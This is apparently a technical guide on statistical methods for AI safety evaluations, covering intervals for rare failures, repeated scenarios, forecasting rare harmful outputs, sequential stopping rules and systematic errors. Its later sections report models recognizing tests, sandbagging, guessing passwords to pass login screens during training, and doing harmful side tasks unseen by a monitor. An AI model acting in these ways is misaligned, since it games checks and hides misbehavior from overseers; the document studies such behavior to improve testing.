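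To compare the methods, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

That small shortfall is an average over all possible rates, but safety tests mostly deal with rates near zero, where the approximation is worst. If the true failure rate is 1%, 100 runs produce no failures 37% of the time, and the usual interval then contains only zero. As a result, the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

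Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true rate that is compatible with the result, using the standard error that each candidate rate would itself imply. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior. After f failures in n runs, the failure rate has a Beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice. The extra width is fairly harmless for a release decision, because an upper limit that is slightly too high does less damage than one that is too low.

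Comparing a new model with an old one takes even more runs when failures are rare. At the usual 5% significance level, having an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 independent runs of each model, while a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200. Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and analyzing the difference on each, because models tend to do badly on the same questions and much of the random variation cancels out. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third without adding runs.

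### Repeats of the same scenario

The calculations so far assume that every run is independent, but ten runs of the same scenario are not. If the scenario contains an unusually tempting shortcut, the model is more likely to cheat in all ten. The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures the strength of this effect. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes it as the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if the model is equally likely to fail in every scenario, and 1 if each scenario either always or never makes it fail.

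Survey statisticians account for this with the design effect, the factor by which correlation increases the variance of an average. With m runs per scenario,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 runs carry about as much information as 300 ÷ 5.5 = 55 independent ones. If all 300 are clean, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 5.5% instead of 1%, and the likelihood ratio against a 2% failure rate is about 0.33 instead of 0.002. These figures are rough because the design effect corrects the width of an interval, and the exact chance of a clean result depends on how the failures are spread across scenarios.

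More repeats would hardly help. Even unlimited runs of the same 30 scenarios would be worth at most 30 ÷ 0.5 = 60 independent runs. If the model always misbehaves in 2% of situations and never in the others, repeats don't help at all, and 30 scenarios chosen at random will miss every dangerous situation 55% of the time. The company in the running example needs a ratio below 0.45, so in this case it should hold the model after 300 clean runs on 30 scenarios but release it after 300 clean runs on 300 different scenarios.

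Some repetition may still make sense, because a new scenario costs more than a new run. If writing and checking a scenario costs c times as much as one run, the most efficient number of runs per scenario is √(c × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ). With c = 9 and ρ = 0.5, that is three. The budget for the 30 scenarios with ten runs each would cover 47 scenarios with three runs each. Those 141 runs would be worth about 70 independent runs, compared with 55 for the original 300.

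Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the same correction increased the standard error by only 10%. Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to the same question as answers to separate questions.

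Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a mathematics test that generates many variants of each problem from a template. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation within templates was about 0.74. Among software tasks from the same code repository, it was only about 0.04, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

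The correlations range from 0.04 to 0.74, so testers can't safely guess the value for a new evaluation or estimate it well from a test with only a few sources. Qiu tried a common correction, resampling whole templates, and with ten templates the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With a single code repository, the intervals never contained the true score because there was no second repository to compare it with. When Qiu used a correlation estimated from separate pilot data, the intervals for average scores contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time. A company that runs similar evaluations on each new model should already have such data. However, Qiu studied tests of ability, and the correlations for misbehavior may differ.

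Whether repeats help also depends on what the testers want to know. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, which presents the guidance document AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider population of similar questions. By repeating the same questions, testers can estimate benchmark accuracy as precisely as they like. A release decision nearly always depends on generalized accuracy, which requires more questions to estimate precisely.

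NIST tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analyzed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty along with each AI model's ability. This method gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averages and showed where the variation came from, but it requires more assumptions. The AI models scored about 83% on both the questions about tables and those about logical fallacies, but their answers varied less when a table question was repeated. Extra repeats would therefore improve the estimate less for the table questions than for the fallacy questions, and extra questions would improve it more.

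NIST offers no single formula for every evaluation, and its guidance is still developing. NIST took comments on the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary and divides them into choosing a benchmark, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. In July, the international network NAAIMES (2026) built on that draft in a guide for third-party evaluators. In November, NIST requested comments on another draft, about measuring how much a model adds to what people can do (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

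### Forecasting behavior too rare to observe

Better intervals don't solve the problem of rare behavior. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times. Counting such failures directly would take billions of runs.

One way around this is to get more information from each query. If testers try each query once, one that produces a harmful reply once in 100 attempts will probably look the same as one that never does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the probability p that each query would produce the behavior. They either sampled many replies or calculated the probability of a particular reply from the model's word probabilities. They then converted each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and plotted the ten highest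 scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that scored at least as high. The points often lay close to a straight line, which can be extended to forecast the highest score among many more queries than were tested.

The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of one particular harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict for 90,000, 86% were that close. The average error was still a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler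 method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of a fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies and searched them for keywords. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts. None of the experiments covered a deployment more than 1,000 times the size of the test, or one in which people asked different kinds of questions from those in the test.

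Later results are mixed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful requests to forecast the risk from the other 70%, and found the forecasts reliable. But this was an easy test, since the second group was only about twice as large as the first. The set also consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, so if the split was random, nearly every request had versions in both groups.

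In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method of Jones and colleagues on real user messages marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, the forecast from 250 messages for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

Such a forecast can fail when the test leaves out the kind of query that is riskiest. The line then describes only the common queries, and fitting it more carefully doesn't help. This may explain why the method did better in the original study, where all the requests came from the same kind of machine-written prompt. Real users are more varied, so a low forecast from a small test is weak grounds for releasing a model. Schwarzer and Niekum found that missing kinds of queries push the forecast down, so a high forecast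 is a better reason to hold the model back.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast. This cut the squared error about 60-fold in a game where the model had to protect a password, but only about threefold on the toxic messages. They tested it on models of at most 8 billion parameters and warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

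In another approach, importance sampling, testers sample from a version of the model altered to misbehave more often. They correct for the alteration by weighting each bad output by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the altered model misbehaves in one run in ten, and the original produces those outputs a thousandth as often, the estimated rate is 1 in 10,000. The estimate is good only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

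OpenAI has tried using far more data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations, counted the misbehavior, and compared these forecasts with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the results. Most were within a factor of two to five, but the worst was too low by a factor of 21. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of the model using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, and the real figure was 35.2. A larger sample would not have removed that error, which came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay at the previous model's level, although they did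 better for the behaviors whose rates changed most.

Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehavior. Assuming that they would find anything that appeared at least ten times, they calculated that they could reliably detect only behaviors that occurred in at least 0.00286% of replies. The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower, but it assumes that testers would recognize a single case of a behavior they had never seen before. At a million replies a day, a behavior just below the researchers' threshold would occur nearly 30 times a day.

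## When to stop testing

The rule of three and the intervals built on it assume that testers choose the number of runs before they see any results, but many testers decide as they go. A company hoping to show that its new model cheats less than the old one might compare them after 100 runs each, find no clear difference, run another 100 and look again. If it stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, its chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist is well above 5%.

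### Why repeated checking misleads

When there is no real difference, a 5% significance test still finds one 5% of the time, and every extra check raises the total risk of a false positive. *Interim Monitoring* (University of Washington lecture notes, 2023) puts that risk at 8.3% with two equally spaced checks, 14.2% with five and 19.3% with ten. With no limit on the number of checks, it reaches 100%. Five checks of the same experiment carry less risk than five separate experiments, which would carry 22.6%, because each check reuses the data from the earlier ones.

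*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial of a treatment with no effect. With 143 patients in each group, about 41% of the planned number, 29 patients had done well in one group and 45 in the other. That difference was significant, so a team that stopped then would have announced a false result. At the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but this was less than five percentage points and no longer significant.

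Testers can correct for this by asking for stronger evidence at each check. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that someone who plans ten checks can keep the total risk at 5% by requiring a significance level of 1.07% at each.

### Wald's test, one run at a time

During the Second World War, factories checked the quality of their output with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The test keeps a running score, which the tester may check after every item, and stops when the score reaches one of two limits.

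To use it on an AI model, the testers first choose two failure rates that they want to tell apart. Suppose a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs is safe enough to release and one that misbehaves in 5% is dangerous. They also choose the error rates they can accept, here 5% for both false alarms and false passes. The score starts at zero, and each run adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio:

for a failure, ln(0.05 ÷ 0.01) = 1.61

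for a clean run, ln(0.95 ÷ 0.99) = −0.041

A failure counts for about 39 times as much as a clean run because failures are rare under both hypotheses but five times as common under one of them. The limits depend only on the error rates:

upper limit = ln((1 − false pass rate) ÷ false alarm rate) = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94

lower limit = ln(false pass rate ÷ (1 − false alarm rate)) = ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) = −2.94

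The model fails if the score reaches the upper limit and passes if it reaches the lower limit of −2.94. Otherwise the testers do another run. A model with no failures passes after 72 runs. One failure isn't enough to fail the model, but a second within the first 8 runs is.

| Failures so far | Model fails if the latest failure came by run | Model passes if it reaches run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
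| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |

The limits cap the false alarm rate because any sequence of results that ends in a fail verdict is at least 19 times as probable at a failure rate of 5% as at 1%. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1 at the 5% rate, so they add up to at most 1/19, or 5.3%, at the 1% rate. The actual false alarm rate in this example is only about 3%, because a failure usually carries the score well past the limit. The false pass rate is almost exactly 5%, because each clean run moves the score only slightly.

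A test with a fixed number of runs needs 181 runs to keep both error rates at or below 5%, and the model fails the test if five or more runs fail. Wald's test needs about 112 runs on average if the true failure rate is 1%, and about 79 if it is 5%.

In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that any other test with error rates no higher than those of Wald's test needs at least as many runs on average, whether the true failure rate is 1% or 5%. The proof assumes that the runs are independent, that each has the same chance of failure, and that the true rate is one of the two the testers named.

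AI evaluations can break all three conditions. Repeats of one scenario are correlated, so the score moves too fast and the test stops too soon. A model's true failure rate may also lie between the two chosen rates. In that case, a test with independent runs is still certain to end, but it can take a long time. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical researchers rarely adopted Wald's test because it is then "bound to continue infinitely", which overstates the delay. At a true rate of 2.5%, the average test length rises to about 155 runs, and about one test in nine is still going after 300. Testers with a release date therefore need a maximum number of runs and a rule for what to conclude if they reach it.

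### Planned checks from clinical trials

The committees that monitor clinical trials usually meet once or twice a year, so they can't check the results after every patient. They use group sequential designs, which allow a few planned checks, each after another batch of patients. These designs also suit AI evaluations, because testers usually run scenarios in parallel batches.

The designs differ in how they divide the total 5% risk among the checks. Stuart Pocock's, from 1977, requires the same significance level every time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's, from 1979, makes it extremely hard to stop at the first check and leaves the last one almost as easy to pass as an ordinary test. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the levels for five checks:

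| Check | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.58% | 0.85% |
| 4 | 5% | 1.58% | 2.28% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.58% | 4.17% |
| Total risk | 14.2% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's design finds large effects sooner than the O'Brien-Fleming design but needs a larger sample when there is no effect. With three checks and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, it needs on average 72% of a fixed design's sample if the effect is real and 114% if there is no effect. The O'Brien-Fleming design needs 80% and 101%. Under Pocock's design, a result at the 3% level at the final check doesn't count as significant, though it would in an ordinary trial. Pocock now recommends against the design, according to the University of Washington notes. It may still be useful for a safety test, since a company that fears a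 frequent, obvious problem will want to find it in the first batch.

Both designs fix the number and spacing of the checks. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this with a "spending function", which sets how much of the 5% testers can use up by the time they have collected a given share of the data. If a batch finishes late, testers work out the limit for the amount of data they have. A Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots from stroke patients used this method and stopped at its first check, after 174 of the planned 690 patients had completed follow-up. Ciolino and colleagues report that the estimated benefit barely changed when the researchers included the patients who were still being followed at that check.

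When a study stops early because of a striking result, luck has usually contributed to that result, so the study's estimate tends to be too large. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols* with ten checks and a true effect of 0.35, the average estimate among trials that found a significant effect was 0.53. Wald's test has the same problem. If the test rejects a model after its second failure, on run 8, the observed failure rate is 25%, but a model with a true rate of 5% has at least two failures in its first eight runs about 6% of the time. The verdict's guarantee still holds, but testers shouldn't publish the 25% as an estimate of how often the model misbehaves.

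### Bets that testers can check at any time

E-values remain valid however often testers check the results and whatever makes them stop, so they don't need the plan that group sequential designs still require. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are evidence that the hypothesis is false.

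Suppose a tester starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that a model fails in 1% of runs. Each failure multiplies the stake by 5, and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.96. If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, so the tester neither gains nor loses on average. In that case, the chance that the stake ever exceeds $20 is at most 1 in 20 by Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) uses for its stopping rule. The tester can therefore check the stake after every run and reject the hypothesis once the stake exceeds $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false rejection.

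The multipliers are the likelihood ratios from Wald's test. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that a test built this way is Wald's test without the lower limit. It can reject a hypothesis but never accept one, so to pass a model, the tester must make a second bet against the hypothesis that the model fails in at least 5% of runs.

For the second bet, a clean run could multiply the stake by 1.042 and a failure by 0.2. The stake then passes $20 after 73 clean runs, and each failure adds about 39 to the number of clean runs needed. A bolder tester could stake everything on the model never failing. Each clean run would then multiply the stake by 1 ÷ 0.95, and the stake would pass $20 after 59 clean runs, close to the 60 given by the rule of three. But a single failure would reduce the stake to zero, and no later run could restore it. Testers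 may change the size of the bet between runs, provided they set it before seeing the next result.

To pass a model with a 5% failure rate no more than 5% of the time, any stopping rule must require at least 59 runs without a failure before passing a model. The probability that such a model gets through n runs without a failure is 0.95^n, which stays above 5% until n reaches 59. Sequential methods therefore save few runs when a model behaves well and the only question is whether a rare failure is still to come, and they save the most when the model is clearly bad.

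A company that follows the running example and updates a fixed prior with likelihood ratios needs no correction for repeated checking. The probability of danger after 72 clean runs is the same whether the company planned 72 runs or stopped there because it liked the results. Statisticians call this the stopping rule principle. But the stopping rule still affects how often the company releases a dangerous model. The company needs a likelihood ratio below 0.45 to release its model, and if it stopped testing as soon as the ratio fell that low, it could pass as many as 45% of dangerous models. A regulator who wants to let through no more than 5% of them would have to require a ratio of 0.05 or lower, which means the results are at least 20 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one.

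### Stopping rules for AI evaluations

Until recently, AI evaluators made little use of these methods. In August 2026, UK AISI released optstop, a free tool that determines during an evaluation which parts need more runs. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, some evaluations now require a model to process hundreds of millions of tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), so wasted runs are expensive.

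*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the rules optstop uses to end testing early. As results come in, optstop calculates a 97% Bayesian interval for the model's score on each question and each group of questions. It stops testing a question or group when the interval is narrower than a chosen width. A width of 0.05 means the interval extends about 2.5 percentage points either side of the estimate. A second rule ends testing when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. If neither rule applies, the evaluation runs to its planned end.

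A rule that stops testing once the interval is narrow enough is most likely to stop too early when success is rare. After a model fails a task 70 times in a row, the estimate of its success rate looks precise, but a single success might be the result testers most need to see. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target.

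Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of scoring (right or wrong, a scale from 0 to 10, and a continuous score) with three levels of performance. Each setting had about 2,000 planned trials, with 200 questions asked ten times each. The tool ran in the background while the evaluation continued to the end, so Pilditch could compare the score at the stopping point with the final score. Stopping early would have cut the number of trials by between 57% and 97%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

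These savings depend on how many trials were originally planned. If 54 trials are enough for the chosen precision, a plan for 2,000 was far too large, and a tester who can run only 200 has far fewer to save. Savings averaged 73% with right-or-wrong scoring, the kind closest to counting misbehavior, and 95% with continuous scores.

None of the nine settings tested the extra caution for rare successes, because the caution begins at 1% and the lowest score was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a success rate of about 0.65%. Without the caution, the tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7%. With it, the tool continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But Pilditch had raised the threshold for the caution from 1% to 10% for this experiment. At the normal threshold, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it.

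The caution applies only to scores near zero, so it doesn't help a tester who records good behavior as a success and gets scores near 100%. For right-or-wrong scores, the tool's model of a group of questions keeps the success rate on every question at or above 0.25%, so it can't distinguish a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 runs from one that occurs once in 10,000. The tool is well suited to measuring how capable an AI model is, but it has not yet been shown to work for deciding when to stop looking for rare misbehavior.

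Two other methods appeared in July 2026. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's design to AI benchmarks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses e-values to build an interval that stays valid after every question, and uses earlier models' answers to predict which questions will be most informative.

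| Method | When it can stop | What it requires | Reported savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| optstop | When an interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking | Questions in random order | 57% to 97% of about 2,000 trials |
| Group sequential | After any planned batch, under one or more of six rules | A maximum number of checks, fixed in advance | 80% for an estimate within 2.5 points |
| E-value intervals | After any question | Earlier models' answers to the same questions | No overall figure |

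Arviv and colleagues used the records of 206 models that interpret images and text. An estimate within 3 points needed about 15% of the benchmark, one within 2 points about 30%, and one within 1.5 points about half. They also compared 1,000 pairs of models. A fixed sample of 1,200 questions could tell the better model from the worse in 55% of pairs, and their method could in 76%. The comparison favors their method because it could use the whole benchmark of about 14,400 questions when a pair was close, and it often had to when the gap was under 1.2 points.

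Hsu and Shekhar report how many of 500 artificial questions each version of their method needed to reach a given precision. Some versions used all 500 without reaching it. Choosing questions at random often worked as well as choosing them strategically. Strategic selection can do worse because it is very unlikely to pick some questions, so the tester has to bet cautiously in case one of them gives an unexpected result. When the new model differed from the earlier ones, the predictions were worse and the intervals shrank more slowly. This is a drawback for safety testing, where the new models that matter most are those that behave unlike their predecessors.

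*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, warns that testing in stages can take longer even when it uses fewer runs. If each run takes half an hour, 300 runs made in parallel finish in half an hour, while 72 runs made one after another take 36 hours. Stopping early helps most when runs are expensive or when testers share capped access to a model. Batches of about 50 runs are a reasonable compromise.

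The number of runs needed also depends on how many separate conclusions testers want to draw. They may want a guarantee for each category of scenario, such as cyberattacks, deception and self-preferential bias, instead of one for the whole test. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, calculates that in a simple case with ten equal categories, a separate guarantee for each category requires at least ten times as many runs as a single overall guarantee.

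### Precise enough, or decided?

Both optstop and the method of Hsu and Shekhar stop testing when an estimate is precise enough, while Wald's test stops when the evidence favors one conclusion strongly enough. Pilditch draws the same distinction and argues that precision suits evaluations meant to describe how well a model performs. A release decision has a different purpose, and either kind of rule can stop testing when the other would continue.

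If a model misbehaves in 30% of runs and the company's limit is 5%, Wald's test from the earlier example would fail it after about eight runs on average. A precision rule that requires a 97% interval no wider than five points would need about 1,600. The more than 1,500 additional runs would show that the rate was close to 30%, but the company would already have known that it couldn't release the model.

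Arviv and colleagues found a milder version of this in their data. They used half of the full benchmark to measure every model to within 2 points, but only 30% when they also dropped each model as soon as it was clearly below a score of 60. Dropping low scorers removed 86 of the 206 models early, and nobody choosing a good model would have needed their exact scores.

Stopping too soon is more dangerous than stopping too late. Suppose testing stops once a 97% interval, starting from a uniform prior, is narrower than five points. If a model never misbehaves, this precision rule stops after 68 clean runs. Multiplying the interval's width by five, as optstop does near zero, delays the stop to about 350. But a company that thinks a dangerous model is equally likely to misbehave in 2% of runs or in 1 in 10,000 needs about 1,050 clean runs to justify release. Both versions of the rule would therefore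 give the company a precise estimate but too little evidence to release the model.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) proposes to stop sampling a prompt once its estimated failure rate settles, which took about 20 to 50 samples. After 50 samples without a failure, the estimate looks settled at zero, but a prompt that produces a harmful reply 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of producing none in 50 samples.

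Clinical trials have formal rules for stopping once the decision is settled. At a planned check, the statisticians calculate the chance that the trial will find a significant effect if it continues, and may stop if that chance is below 10% or 20%. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of intensive blood sugar control in stroke patients that used a different rule for the same purpose. The trial could stop if the difference between the groups was too far from significant at a planned check, and it stopped at the fourth, after enrolling 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. By then 20.5% of patients on the intensive treatment had done well, against 21.6% on the standard one, and the remaining 249 patients were very unlikely to reverse that.

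Stopping as soon as the evidence favors a new action would be a mistake. In the running example, suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 2% of runs and a safe one never does. After 40 clean runs, the chance that the model is dangerous has fallen just below the 4.8% threshold. Releasing it is then only very slightly better than holding it, so if the company stopped there, it would have gained almost nothing from the test.

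The next run is still worth about $94,000, because there is a 4.7% chance that the model is dangerous and a 2% chance that the run would expose a dangerous model, which would save $100 million. After 300 clean runs, another one is worth about $500. The company should continue until the next run is worth less than it costs, which is after about 380 clean runs if each costs $100 and about 270 if each costs $1,000. A rough estimate of the cost is good enough, since a tenfold increase changes the number of runs so little. These figures leave out the cost of delay, which would justify stopping sooner.

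By the same reasoning, a company sometimes shouldn't start testing. If it needs 1,050 clean runs to justify release and outside testers can make only 500 before their access ends, it should hold back the model whatever they find.

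## Errors that more runs do not remove

With enough runs, testers can measure almost exactly how often a model fails a particular test, but the model may still be dangerous. The test may leave out the situation that matters, the grader may overlook the misbehavior, or the model may behave better because it recognizes the test. These errors are systematic, so more runs don't reduce them as they do sampling error.

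### The cap on what a pass can show

Let b be the share of dangerous models that would pass however long the test went on. The other dangerous models misbehave at a rate p and fail the first time they do. If safe models always pass, the likelihood ratio for n clean runs is

b + (1 − b) × (1 − p)^n

Only the second term shrinks toward zero as the number of runs grows, so the ratio can never fall below b. The table shows the result for the running example if b is 20% and p is 2%.

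| Clean runs | Likelihood ratio with no systematic error | Likelihood ratio if b is 20% | Chance of danger if b is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 2.2% |
| 3,000 | below 0.001 | 0.20 | 2.2% |

Because the test misses one dangerous model in five, the company now needs 58 clean runs instead of 40 to get the ratio below 0.45. After about 300 clean runs, more runs barely lower the chance that the model is dangerous, which stays near 2.2%. That is below the company's 4.8% threshold, so it can still release the model.

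Now suppose the loss from releasing a dangerous model were 10,000 instead of 100. The threshold odds fall to 5 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0005, and the required likelihood ratio falls to 0.0045. A pass would still have a ratio of 0.2 even after a million runs, which is about 44 times too high. Even a 1% chance that the whole test can't detect the danger would keep the ratio too high for this company to release the model.

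Several tests with different weaknesses can get below the cap. If each misses 20% of dangerous models and their misses are independent, four passes bring the ratio down to 0.2^4 = 0.0016. But independence is hard to achieve, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the next. Within a single test, five independent sources of error that each let through 5% of dangerous models would together let through 23%.

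Systematic error can also limit how much evidence a fail provides. If 10% of safe models fail because of a flaw in the test, the likelihood ratio of a fail can't exceed 10, so in the running example a fail can't raise the chance of danger above 53%.

Testers can't measure b by running the same model more times. Even if they plant dangerous behavior in ten models and detect it in all ten, the 95% upper limit on the share they would miss is 26%. To show that b is below 0.0045, they would have to detect it in about 670 models in a row. In practice, testers have to look for each source of error separately and judge how large it is.

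### Scenarios that leave out the danger

A model can't fail in a situation it never encounters, so missing scenarios make a pass more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. It lists seven blind spots, including very long tasks, groups of agents working together, languages other than English, and tasks that the model can't complete without breaking out of its sandbox, the closed-off computer it works on. Running ten times as many short conversations in English would not cover any of these.

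Anthropic asked an older model, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. Its review pointed out that the list did not mention the thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions would be enough to describe such behaviors well, and called this an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations.

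An evaluation can miss even common behavior if it lacks the scenario that triggers it. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some computer tasks opened with a login screen but gave the model no password, and that training was rewarding models for guessing one. Its earlier checks had missed such flaws, partly because the older models it used for checking were not capable enough to exploit them. When Anthropic built an evaluation around login screens, every released Claude model it tested tried to get past the login in every run, usually by guessing common passwords, so a single run of the right scenario would have revealed the problem. Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20% of runs.

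Two testers who work separately can roughly estimate how many problems they have both missed. Suppose one lists 20 ways the model could cause harm, the other lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second list includes half of the first, so it probably includes about half of all the ways the model could cause harm. That suggests a total of about 30. The two lists together cover 25, so both testers missed about 5. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. The estimate will be too low if both testers tend to overlook the same things, which is likely if they work for the same company.

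A quicker check is to count how many of the last ten known incidents involving similar models the scenarios would have covered. Testers can then turn the uncovered incidents into new scenarios. Anthropic bases some sessions on real internal work, but only sparingly, because it doesn't want the audit to depend too much on a few situations.

### Too little effort to draw out an ability

The result of a test of what a model can do also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to get the model's best performance. A poor prompt or missing tools make the model look less capable than it is, so this error also makes the model more likely to pass.

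In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for METR to set one, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate weeks-long research projects, but based that judgment partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

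Elicitation made a large difference in Anthropic's tests of whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic used an automated search to find better instructions for the models. In one set of realistic software tasks, these markedly raised the success rate of every model except Claude Sonnet 5, which stayed near zero. Testers using only the standard instructions would have underestimated most of the models.

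A tester in a hurry can spend a day improving the prompts and tools for a few tasks and see how much the scores rise. If they are still rising at the end, the original score is only a lower limit on the model's ability. Giving the model more computing time and asking people who know it well for help will reduce the error, but neither rules out someone finding a better method later.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had a grader check 800 transcripts of tests for dangerous abilities, and it rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. By the rule of three, sandbagging that the grader can recognize occurs in at most about 0.4% of transcripts, but sandbagging that looks like an honest mistake could be more common.

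### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose an automated grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs. In 300 runs of a model that never misbehaves, it will flag about six. If one flag is enough to fail the evaluation, fewer than one safe model in 400 will pass, so the company learns almost nothing from a failure. If the testers dismiss six flags as normal, they may overlook a real case among them.

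A formula from 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI graders, corrects for both kinds of mistake. Let f be the share of harmless runs that the grader flags and s the share of real misbehavior that it catches. The flagged runs are a mixture of the two:

observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

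If the grader catches 80% of misbehavior, wrongly flags 2% of clean runs, and flags 12 of 300 runs in total, the observed rate is 4% and the corrected rate is (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02) = 2.6%. With six flags the corrected rate is zero, and with three it is negative, which the testers should report as zero.

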